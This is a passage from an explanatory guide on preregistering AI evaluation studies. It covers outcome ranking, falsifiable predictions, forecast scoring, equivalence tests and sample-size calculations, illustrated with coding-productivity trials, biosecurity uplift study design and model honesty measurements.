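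The team could instead rank its outcomes in advance, test them in that order, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. Each test can use the 0.05 threshold rather than a stricter one. If unsafe advice were ranked first, its p-value of 0.04 would count as a confirmatory result. If correctness were ranked first, the team would have to stop there, since the models scored about the same on it, and could report the safety finding only as exploratory.

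A stricter rule is to call the study a success only if every primary outcome passes. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, but it lowers the chance of success. With two independent outcomes and 80% power for each, the chance that both pass is 64%.

A team that knows how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other can avoid the problem by adding up the harms. Suppose it multiplies the rate of unsafe advice by 1,000 and the rate of needless refusals by 100. A model with 3% unsafe advice and 12% needless refusals has a total harm of 42. A model with 4% unsafe advice and 1% needless refusals has a total of 41, so it is slightly better despite giving more unsafe advice.

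### More code, but not much more software

In studies of AI and programming, the result can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated the effects of adopting three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The effects shrink as the measure moves from typing code towards finished software.

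| Measure | Level after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A writer could honestly report from the same data that AI raised coding activity by 180% or that it raised releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also measured actual use in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. They attribute the gap between code and releases to the fact that people still have to review, test and launch what the AI writes.

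The right row depends on the decision. A manager deciding how many code reviewers to hire needs the figure for pull requests. An investor who expects AI to produce more software that people use should look at releases and downloads, because lines of code would badly mislead them.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, possibly just as they were getting busier, which could bias the estimates. To reduce that bias, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and checked that the two groups had been following similar trends. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and they did not cover software that companies build for internal use. The 30% also excludes any contribution from agents that work alone, for which the researchers calculated no effect on releases because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts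 worker productivity*, those agents cannot release software directly.

### What METR fixed in advance

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose a different primary measure for its own trial, which was how long each task took. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI.

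"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" measured how long tasks took instead of counting lines of code or pull requests, because AI can raise both counts without making anyone more productive, for instance by writing longer code that does the same job. Developers took 19% longer to finish when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They also wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work, so a trial judged by lines of code might have suggested a gain, although a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

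Hardly anyone expected a slowdown. Before each task was assigned, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and their forecasts implied that AI would cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts forecast 38%.

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, which kept them from choosing easier tasks for one condition. While the trial was still running, the researchers also sent outside forecasters instructions that defined the speedup as a ratio of average completion times, so 88 people had a copy of the definition before the final result was known.

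They did not fix everything, and they mention no registration or dated analysis plan. They had begun with a different method of randomisation and dropped it after 25 tasks, although leaving those tasks out gives a similar slowdown of 20%. The ratio they had described to the forecasters gives a slowdown of 34%. The published 19% comes from a regression that also allows for how long the developer expected the task to take without AI:

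log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The slowdown is e^β − 1. The adjustment is reasonable because the tasks that happened to fall in the AI group had slightly longer forecasts, which the developers made before assignment. It also made the surprising result smaller. Still, readers have no dated record showing that the researchers chose the regression before seeing what each method would give.

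The estimand is the effect of allowing AI, whether or not the developer used it. In a sample of screen recordings, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was not allowed. The researchers kept such tasks in their assigned groups, which is called the treatment-policy strategy. The result is useful to a manager deciding whether to permit AI tools, but it does not isolate the effect of using them.

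METR also chose its headline after seeing the data. In a post about the paper, METR says it considered leading with the gap between forecasts and results, which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. It led with the slowdown because it thought anything else would underplay a real measured effect. Both findings were true and METR explained its choice well, but if it had ranked them in a registration, it would not have had to choose afterwards.

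### When people refuse the comparison

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, though both intervals include zero.

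METR does not take these results at face value, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose 100 tasks each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 200 hours to 160, a saving of 20%. If developers hold back those 40 tasks because they are unwilling to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. That result is correct for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent all the work developers do.

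Some developers also ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Holding tasks back before assignment changes which tasks are studied, but abandoning them afterwards also makes the AI and no-AI groups less comparable.

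METR concludes that its figures probably understate the speedup and are a poor guide to its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), tries to estimate how large the understatement might be. The average speedup in METR's data was 6%, but it was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI would have helped them most, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, because it gave larger differences, and presents the 20% only as a rough guide to how selection might affect the result.

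METR is considering several other designs, each of which would measure something slightly different. If METR set the tasks itself, developers could not leave any out, but the tasks might not resemble their real work. If it assigned each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, the developers' choice of tasks would matter less, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Help for novices or help for experts?

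Researchers disagree about whom to study when they test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The largest public trial so far measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work, but critics think it is more important to measure how much it helps experts.

The argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. In this simple model, AI would add equally to the expected number of attacks from each group only if it raised an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's.

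The argument for testing experts is partly about timing. Experts know which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a model will help them before it helps beginners. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past cases also give some reason to think that experts may be more likely than other people to attack. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. An expert's attack might also kill more people.

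Much of the disagreement comes from people having different decisions in mind. A developer who wants to know when to start tightening its safeguards needs an early warning, so how much the model helps experts is the better primary outcome. A developer deciding whether to give the public unrestricted access needs an estimate of the total added risk, and novices could account for most of that total once a model can help them at all. People with some training, such as a biology degree, are neither novices nor experts, but they matter to both decisions.

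Experts are harder to study than novices, because a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in the laboratory differ far more than two beginners do. One proposal is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in varying order. This compares each expert with themselves, though what they learn in the first task may still help them in the second. By the drug guideline's reasoning, researchers should not choose novices just because they are easier to recruit and compare. They should settle the question first, and change it only if they cannot find a design that would answer it reliably.

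## How do you write a prediction that the data can prove wrong?

After choosing a primary outcome, a team has to write down the value it expects. "The larger model will be more honest" is too vague to register, because the team could fit almost any result to it. If the larger model told fewer lies but bluffed more often when it didn't know an answer, the team could still claim the prediction was right, and a critic could dispute that by citing the bluffing.

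A prediction that can fail has six parts. The table fills them in for the honesty claim.

| Part | For the honesty claim |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The percentage of answers in which a model states something false, although it gave the true answer to a neutral version of the question |
| Conditions | Two named model versions at default settings, with 3,500 prompts each from the same pool, all of which give the model a reason to lie |
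| Direction or size | Lower for the larger model, or lower by a stated amount |
| Time frame | All answers collected from 1 to 7 March |
| Test | A 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's percentage minus the larger model's |
| Result that counts against it | An interval that lies wholly outside the predicted values |

A deadline matters most for forecasts about models that don't exist yet, because without one, nobody can ever count the forecast as wrong.

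With the rest fixed, the team can make a directional prediction, for example that the larger model will lie less often than the smaller one. Or it can make a magnitude prediction, which also specifies the size of the difference, for example that the larger model's rate will be 10 to 16 percentage points lower.

A directional prediction can specify everything except the size of the effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people who check a language model's answers, registered that the mean number of questions answered correctly "will be higher for the intervention group" than for the control group. Anyone can calculate those means, but a gain of a tenth of a question would satisfy the prediction as well as a gain of five. Leaving out the test is worse, because the result then can't be graded at all. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*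 (2026) registered some quantities with neither a test nor a minimum value, so it could only describe those results.

### Why a risky prediction earns more credit

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued from the 1960s onwards that the riskier a prediction is, the more its success supports the theory behind it. A theory of climate gains little support from correctly predicting that it will rain at some point in April. If it correctly predicts which days, people should take it seriously, because a wrong theory would almost certainly have got them wrong.

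Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × (chance of success if the hypothesis is right ÷ chance of success if it is wrong)

Suppose model size has no real effect on honesty. The larger model will still score higher in about half of all studies by luck, so a prediction that only says which model will score higher has a 50% chance of coming true. Even if the prediction were certain to come true under the hypothesis that larger models are more honest, a success would only double the odds of that hypothesis (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). A reader who started at even odds should then think the hypothesis at most 67% likely.

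Now suppose that, if the team's hypothesis is wrong, the difference is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 points in favour of the smaller model to 20 points in favour of the larger one. The window from 10 to 16 covers 6 of those 40 points, so the result would land inside it by luck 15% of the time. A successful prediction can then multiply the odds that the hypothesis is right by up to 1 ÷ 0.15, or almost seven, which would raise the same reader's confidence from 50% to as much as 87%.

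These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The hypothesis guarantees success if it is right. Chance variation usually prevents this. If the true difference is 13 points and the standard error is 3, the estimate lands in the window only 68% of the time, and success multiplies the odds by about four and a half.
- If the hypothesis is wrong, every value in the 40-point range is equally likely. If larger models in the same family have usually been 10 to 16 points better, anyone could have predicted the window from past results, and hitting it says little about the team's particular theory.
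- The team did not stretch the range. Calling 80 points plausible would halve the apparent role of luck.
- The team registered one window and would have reported a miss.

The directional figure also assumes that the team looks only at which model came out ahead. If the team requires a statistically significant lead, luck produces one in the predicted direction only 2.5% of the time when there is no effect. With 80% power, success would then multiply the odds against "no effect" by 32. Meehl replied that an effect of exactly zero is rarely the only alternative to the prediction. Two different models nearly always differ a little, so a team with enough prompts will find a significant difference, and a team with no insight will predict its direction correctly about half the time. More data therefore makes a directional prediction easier to pass and a magnitude prediction harder.

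Whether predictions specify a direction or a size can considerably change a study's success rate. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on a type of neural-network layer, logged 130 predictions before running its experiments. Of these, 83 (64%) met their registered threshold. Another 14 had the right direction but missed the threshold, so judging by direction alone would have raised the success rate to 75%.

A team can also register what a rival explanation predicts, which gives readers a definite prediction for the "if it is wrong" side of the ratio. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) did this for its mathematics experiments and worded the two explanations so that at most one could hold. It registered 70 predictions for the original experiments and 17 more during revision, of which 7 failed.

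### Supported, contradicted or undecided

A team can test its prediction by comparing the confidence interval with the range of predicted values. If the whole interval lies inside that range, the data support the prediction. If the whole interval lies outside, the data contradict it. If only part of the interval lies inside, the result is inconclusive.

With 3,500 prompts per model and lying rates of roughly 30% and 17%, the interval would be about 4 points wide. The same result can then lead to different verdicts on the two honesty predictions.

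| Interval for the larger model's advantage | "Lies less often" | "Lies 10 to 16 points less often" |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Supported | Supported |
| 7 to 11 | Supported | Undecided |
| 2 to 6 | Supported | Contradicted |
| −2 to 2 | Undecided | Contradicted |
| −6 to −2 | Contradicted | Contradicted |

With only 800 prompts per model, the interval would be about 8 points wide, too wide to fit inside a 6-point window. The study therefore could not support the magnitude prediction, even if the prediction were exactly right.

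Some teams instead register a threshold and treat any result that misses it as a failure. In the pilot for *Not One Belief* (2026), the team predicted that a model's stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer. It fell by 0.17, which contradicts the prediction. The team also predicted that a measure taken from inside the model would forecast its correctness better than its stated confidence did. The advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the result doesn't settle which was better. But it missed both registered thresholds, and the team dropped the hypothesis, as it had said it would. The team labelled almost everything it found afterwards as exploratory.

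A rule can also be so strict that a true hypothesis would fail it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) registered two hypotheses with 54 scientific checks each, and required every check to pass. It also ruled out in advance substituting a later threshold or a favourable subgroup. These rules left no room for discretion, but a true hypothesis with a 95% chance of passing each of 54 independent checks would pass them all only 6% of the time. The strictness hardly mattered here, since one hypothesis failed 47 checks and the other failed 42.

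### Predicting that nothing much will change

Sometimes a team predicts that two models will not differ meaningfully, for example that the newer help-line model will refuse harmless requests about as often as the older one. A non-significant result does not show this, because a very small study would almost always give one. The team needs an equivalence test, for which it first fixes a margin, the largest difference in refusal rates that it will still treat as equal.

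Suppose a team predicts that two models' refusal rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. The team tests whether it can rule out a difference of 3 points or more in each direction, with each test at the 0.05 level. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. If each model refuses 10% of 200 requests, the interval runs from −4.9 to +4.9 and the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 requests per model and the same refusal rates, it runs from −2.2 to +2.2, which supports the prediction.

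A statistically significant difference can still pass an equivalence test. If the 90% interval ran from 0.4 to 1.6 points, the models would differ, but by too little to matter. The result therefore depends on the margin, and a team that chose the margin after seeing the data could nearly always make it wide enough to pass. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, registered its margins on the Open Science Framework before data collection. The team later changed its main statistical model and recorded the change in a public log.

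### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters often give a probability, which one outcome can't prove wrong. If a team gives an 80% chance that the larger model will lie less often, and it lies more often, the team may have been unlucky. Readers can still score the forecast and compare it with others.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

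The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The penalty is 1.6 for a failed 80% forecast, 4.6 for a failed 99% forecast, and infinite for a failed claim of certainty.

Statisticians grade a range with the interval score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, so lower scores are better. For a range that the forecaster expects to contain the result 80% of the time, the penalty is ten times the distance by which it missed. If the team gives 10 to 16 points and the result is 13, the score is 6. If the result is 18, the score is 6 + 10 × 2, or 26. A cautious team that gave 0 to 30 would score 30 in both cases, which is worse than the narrow range's score even when the narrow range misses by 2 points. If the narrow range missed by 3, its score would be 36, worse than the cautious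 team's.

These scores become informative over many forecasts. About 16 of every 20 such ranges should contain the result. If all 20 do, the ranges are probably too wide.

### The right direction and the wrong number

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 AI agents that discuss whether a claim about the climate is true. Each agent reads only some of the others' messages, and a higher "crowding level" means it reads fewer. After putting 31,824 queries to single agents, Fukushima calculated that groups would stop settling on the wrong answer above a crowding level of 0.435, where each agent reads messages from fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average.

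Before running any groups, Fukushima registered a prediction that the transition would occur at 0.435 ± 0.03. The registration defined the transition as the level at which the share of groups ending on the wrong answer fell below 20%, counting only groups that started with at most 8 of the 32 agents correct.

Fukushima ran 1,414 group discussions. As crowding rose from 0.20 to 1.00, the share of groups ending on the wrong answer fell from 98% to 75%. This result would have supported a prediction that only said more crowding would help. The registered prediction gave a number, and it failed. Because the wrong-answer rate never came near 20%, Fukushima didn't have to judge whether the prediction had failed.

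Fukushima explained the result afterwards. A claim's wording pushes an agent towards an answer before it reads any messages, and Fukushima had assumed the average push from a different set of claims. With each claim's own push, again measured on single agents, the same theory reproduced the outcomes fairly well. Fukushima states that these later calculations were not registered.

The registered test was also flawed, because the theory describes where groups eventually end up but the discussions stopped after eight rounds. When Fukushima simulated eight rounds under the original theory, the wrong-answer rate passed 20% only at a crowding level of 0.63, so the prediction of 0.435 would have failed even if the theory had been right. The results still contradict the theory, because at a crowding level of 1.00 the wrong-answer rate was 0.1% in the simulation and 75% in the real groups. But the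 flaw is a good reason to try out a decision rule on simulated data before registering it.

Fukushima then registered a second experiment, in which three explanations of the push made different predictions. Agents might favour whatever a claim asserts, favour falsehoods, or follow what the model already believes. Fukushima reworded four false claims to deny what they had originally asserted. The groups sided with the reworded claims too, which only the first explanation predicted. The dates of both registrations come from Fukushima's own files, not a public registry.

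### Verdicts that the authors had to revise

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, tested 49 models on conversations that call for emotional support. They wrote down ten hypotheses before scoring the data, and report six as falsified, two as supported, one as partly supported and one as deferred.

For some hypotheses, the registered rule gave an unambiguous result. The team predicted that "advice restraint", knowing when not to offer advice, would jump between particular model sizes. It measured the jump with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how often each model outscores the other. The hypothesis required at least 0.55, with a fallback of 0.50. The two transitions it named gave 0.05 and 0.21, so the prediction failed by either threshold.

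The count of six falsifications includes one that was not independent of the others and one that later analysis put in doubt. The first hypothesis combined two others, so it failed automatically when they did. The second predicted that models which use only some of their parameters for each word would do worse than comparable models which use all of them. The raw data showed the opposite, but Huang and colleagues then found that some smaller models had been showing users their private reasoning. Once those conversations were removed, the largest pair of models fitted the original prediction. Huang and colleagues downgraded the result to exploratory but still counted it among the six.

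They also revised a conclusion they had drawn from a seemingly successful prediction. They had predicted that reasoning models would not generally outperform ordinary chat models, and three reasoning models seemed to confirm it. They then drew a stronger conclusion from the same data, that reasoning makes a model worse at holding back advice. They withdrew that claim after switching reasoning on and off within 11 models, which gave three significant increases and no significant decreases. Both revisions were sensible, but they were based on the authors' judgement, not the registered rule.

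The same authors registered 11 forecasts about models they had not yet tested. They predicted that Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 6.8 and 8.2 for advice restraint, on a scale from 1 to 10, and that a score above 8.5 or below 6.5 would falsify the forecast. A score outside the predicted range but within those limits would leave the forecast undecided. Some of the other forecasts are harder to prove wrong. For GPT-5.5 they predicted 5.5 to 7.5 but said only that a score above 7.5 would falsify the forecast, so a score of 4 would miss the range without falsifying it. Another forecast gives one range if the developer continues its usual training and a higher range if it trains the model not to flatter users. Outsiders may never learn which of these happened, so the authors could choose whichever range fits the score.

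### Predictions that nobody can score

A measurement can also break down, leaving a prediction neither right nor wrong. Li and Sreedhar planned for this in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026). They trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", then unlearned it in the same training run. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named seven results that would seriously damage their account, and two occurred.

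Li and Sreedhar decided in advance what would make a prediction unscoreable. One of their measures had to reach a minimum value, and an edit to the training text could not damage unrelated skills. In one experiment they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names at three rates. The middle rate destroyed the rule, as predicted, but also damaged two other skills in two of three runs. They recorded the prediction as unscoreable, although ignoring the condition would have given them another success.

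They also committed the scoring program before reading the data. For the experiments that edited the training text, they wrote a second program from the registered wording and checked that both gave the same verdicts on made-up results. The pass rate is 65% among scoreable predictions and 52% among all 42. Readers need both figures because a team could easily hide failures by declaring predictions unscoreable after seeing the results.

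The rules still left two terms for Li and Sreedhar to define. They had predicted that unrelated skills would stay "within noise", without giving a number, and that a check would "fail", without saying what counted as failing. They defined both terms when they came to score the results, before calculating the verdicts. The delay probably made no difference, because the unrelated skills scored between 0.98 and 1.00 throughout and the check passed in every run.

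### When the rule gives a misleading answer

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied how similarly different AI models represent the same inputs, and published a table of every registered prediction with its outcome. In one part of the study, they trained 96 pairs of models and counted how many pairs agreed within a set tolerance. They planned to call the agreement reliable if at least 92 pairs agreed, unreliable if 69 or fewer did, and inconclusive in between. They based these cut-offs on confidence bounds for the true rate of agreement. In one case they predicted reliable agreement, but 82 pairs agreed, which was in the inconclusive range, and they recorded the prediction as failed.

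The table also shows that a registered rule can return a false or fragile verdict. In one test, the registered wording returned the label "genuine global loss", meaning that a trend had truly disappeared. The trend was still there, and the test had shown only that one suspected cause did not explain it, so Shi and colleagues printed the label and marked it "false as worded". In another test, at most 21 of 96 pairs agreed under the registered tolerance, but 95 agreed when the tolerance was 7.8% larger, so they declined to draw a firm conclusion.

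They had also predicted that two quantities would cancel out, but hadn't defined how close to zero the sum had to be. The sums came to between 0.03 and 0.06, so they reported the numbers without saying whether the prediction held. The vague prediction helped them write a precise one for a follow-up with different models. Before collecting any scores, they specified that the median sum had to be within 0.03 of zero and at least 80% of pairs within 0.05. The median was 0.006, and all 15 pairs were within 0.05.

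In the same follow-up, they registered the minimum gap between two rival predictions that the data could distinguish. The minimum was 0.113 and the actual gap was 0.092, so they reported the comparison as uninformative. Without that condition, they could have declared whichever prediction was closer to the data the winner.

### Is a prediction worth more than an explanation?

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about whether a theory gets more support from predicting a fact than from explaining one already known. William Whewell thought that successful predictions were especially strong evidence, a view called predictivism. John Stuart Mill replied that a fact supports a theory equally well no matter when people learned it.

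Mercury's orbit is a famous case supporting Mill's side. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein derived that figure from general relativity. Physicists rightly took this as strong evidence for the theory, even though the fact was old, because the theory had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit it.

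*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) raises a similar objection against preregistration, using Karl Popper's idea of a severe test. For Popper, a test is severe if the result would be likely under the theory and unlikely on background knowledge alone. Neither probability depends on when the prediction was made, so a reader could in principle judge both from the finished paper. The paper also argues that preregistration doesn't help readers judge severity if researchers may depart from their plans.

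Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober answered most of this in 2004 with a more moderate form of predictivism. They argued that timing matters as a clue to whether a theory overfits the data. A researcher who builds a theory with all the data in view can add details until it fits, including details that fit only the noise, but can't do this with data they haven't seen.

In the honesty example, a result would land in the window by luck 15% of the time, which makes the prediction fairly risky. If the team privately tried seven unrelated windows, a result would land in at least one of them by luck 68% of the time. If the team drew the window around the result, success was certain and should not change the odds at all. The published sentence could be identical in all three cases, and the reader could not tell from Popper's two probabilities which one had occurred.

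The value of a dated prediction therefore depends on how much freedom the theory leaves. General relativity left almost none, but most claims in AI evaluation are closer to "larger models are more honest", which leaves a lot. Fukushima's later explanation is in between. Its new inputs came from single agents and were not fitted to the group results, but Fukushima chose which input to replace after seeing the theory fail.

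### Does preregistration depend on significance tests?

Another objection is that preregistration helps only researchers who use p-values, because what a p-value means depends on what other tests the researcher planned or ran. Bayesian researchers start with a probability for each hypothesis and update it using the data they obtained, and in principle that calculation doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

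Bayesian studies can also register rules for when a prediction succeeds or fails. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested whether longer step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at questions with no settled answer, using 7,875 responses from seven models. To succeed, the prediction needed a probability above 95% that longer reasoning did more harm on these questions than on ordinary ones, and an estimated drop in accuracy of more than 6 percentage points. A probability above 95% for the opposite pattern would have falsified the theory.

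The estimated drop was 17.3 points, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 7.7 and 25.5. The rule used no p-value and required the effect to have a minimum size as well as a particular direction. Bogdan had amended it before collecting data, replacing an earlier requirement about the relative size of two effects. The estimate is an average, and the effect varied by model. It was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, weaker in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

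Bayesian researchers also make choices that can change a result, such as which starting probabilities to use, which data to exclude and which measure to report. The help-line team's selective report would have been no less misleading if the team had used Bayesian methods.

Aba Szollosi and colleagues made a stronger version of the objection in 2020. They argued that a statistical test is only as informative as its link to the theory behind it, and that registering the test does not strengthen that link. Meehl, one of the best-known critics of significance testing in psychology, would have agreed with much of this, because he wanted theories precise enough to predict a number. A team that registers "the larger model will lie less often, p < 0.05" has protected itself against some kinds of selective reporting, but it would learn more by working out how large a difference its theory predicts.

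## How many observations are enough?

A team can preregister a precise prediction and still learn almost nothing if its study is too small. A study with low statistical power often misses real differences and tends to overestimate the ones that reach significance.

Suppose the older help-line model answers 80% of all possible questions correctly and the newer one 83%, so the true difference is 3 points in every row of this table. A team gives each model its own random set of questions and tests the difference between their scores at the two-sided 5% level.

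| Questions per model | Chance of a significant result | Average difference in the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | 9.5 points |
| 800 | 34% | 5.1 points |
| 2,600 | 80% | 3.4 points |

With 200 questions per model, about one significant result in 40 would even favour the older model.

A team that hasn't fixed its sample size can also stop collecting data when the result looks good, which pushes the false-positive rate above 5%. The team should therefore register a minimum sample size and the calculation behind it before collecting data.

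### From error rates to a sample size

To calculate the number of questions per model (n), the team needs the error rates it will accept, the variance of the scores (V), and the smallest difference that would change the decision (δ). The standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √(V/n).

1. To keep false positives at 5%, the team counts a difference as significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
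2. If the true difference is δ, 80% of estimates will be higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors.
3. The study therefore has 80% power when δ − 0.84 standard errors = 1.96 standard errors, or δ = 2.80 standard errors.
4. Replacing the standard error with √(V/n) and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ² ≈ 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

If a model answers correctly with probability p, its score on each question has a variance of p(1 − p). For two models with accuracies of 80% and 83%, the variances add up to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.3011. To detect that difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs 7.85 × 0.3011 ÷ 0.03², or about 2,600 questions per model.

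Because the formula squares δ, detecting a smaller difference takes many more questions. To detect a gain from 80% to 81.5%, the team would need about 10,800 questions per model. Raising the power to 90% adds far fewer, since it increases the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.5 and the sample from 2,600 to 3,500.

A larger δ requires fewer prompts, so the team may be tempted to use the difference it hopes for. The original help-line study would have needed about 376 prompts per model for 80% power to detect a fall in unsafe advice from 20% to 12.5%. If a fall to 17% would be enough for the company to switch models, the study would need about 2,600 prompts per model.

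### Giving both models the same questions

The team can save a lot of work by giving both models the same questions. Each question scores +1 if only the newer model gets it right, −1 if only the older one does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The variance comes almost entirely from the questions where the models disagree.

Suppose only the newer model is right on 11.5% of questions and only the older one is right on 8.5%, so they disagree on 20%. The average score is 0.03, the same 3-point difference as before. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average, or 0.20 − 0.03² = 0.1991. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1991 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,740 questions. Each model answers about a third fewer questions than in the unpaired design, and the team writes 1,740 questions instead of about 5,250. The matching significance test is McNemar's test, which compares the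 two kinds of disagreement.

How much pairing reduces the number of answers needed depends on how often the models disagree, which the team has to estimate from earlier runs. Two models with unrelated errors would disagree on about 30% of these questions, and pairing would not reduce the number. Two versions of the same model might disagree on only 10%, and then about 860 questions would be enough.

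*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that later work on evaluation statistics often builds on, recommends five practices: reporting standard errors, adjusting them when questions come in related groups, sampling several answers per question to reduce noise, using paired comparisons, and calculating power in advance. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The example needs fewer questions than the 1,740 above because it assumes continuous scores with no randomness in the answers.

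The methods were not new. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements Miller's recommendations, describes all its routines as decades old. Dallas Card and colleagues had also shown in 2020 that many language test sets were too small to reliably detect the effects that papers reported.

The paired calculation is still easy to get wrong. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a shortcut that multiplies the answer from a calculator for unpaired studies by one minus the correlation between the models. For three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala tried, this gave about half the correct number, for example 515 questions instead of 1,028 to tell 65% from 60%. Kotawala did not check how often published evaluations contain this mistake. The paper also treats Miller's sample-size formula as an unpaired one, although Miller derived it for paired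 comparisons.

Even a large benchmark can be too small to rank similar models. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in a top ten for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, that was too few to give 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed. All four gaps were below one percentage point, and few buyers would choose a model because of a difference that small.

### Showing that failures are rare

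For the safeguard decision, the help-line team has one model and wants to show that its failure rate is below 4%, the rate at which the safeguard starts to pay for itself. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of n independent runs without a failure would be 0.96ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 74 runs (4.9%), so 74 runs without a failure would exclude a rate of 4% or more at 95% confidence.

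When there are no failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses it to show that a team would need about three billion runs without a failure to certify, by testing alone, that a program fails less than once in a billion runs.

The 74-run plan often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, a quarter of the company's limit, would get through 74 runs without a failure only 48% of the time (0.99⁷⁴). The team can fix this by planning more runs and permitting a few failures. Each plan below has less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a 4% failure rate.

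| Failures permitted | Runs needed | Chance that a 1% model passes | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 48% | 22% |
| 1 | 117 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 156 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 192 | 87% | 46% |

A team that expects a failure rate of about 1% could reasonably choose 192 runs. If it expects 2%, it needs a larger plan, because the 192-run plan will fail more often than it succeeds. The team has to choose its plan before the first run. If it planned for 74 runs with no failures but would switch to the 117-run plan after seeing one, a model with a 4% failure rate would pass 7.5% of the time overall.

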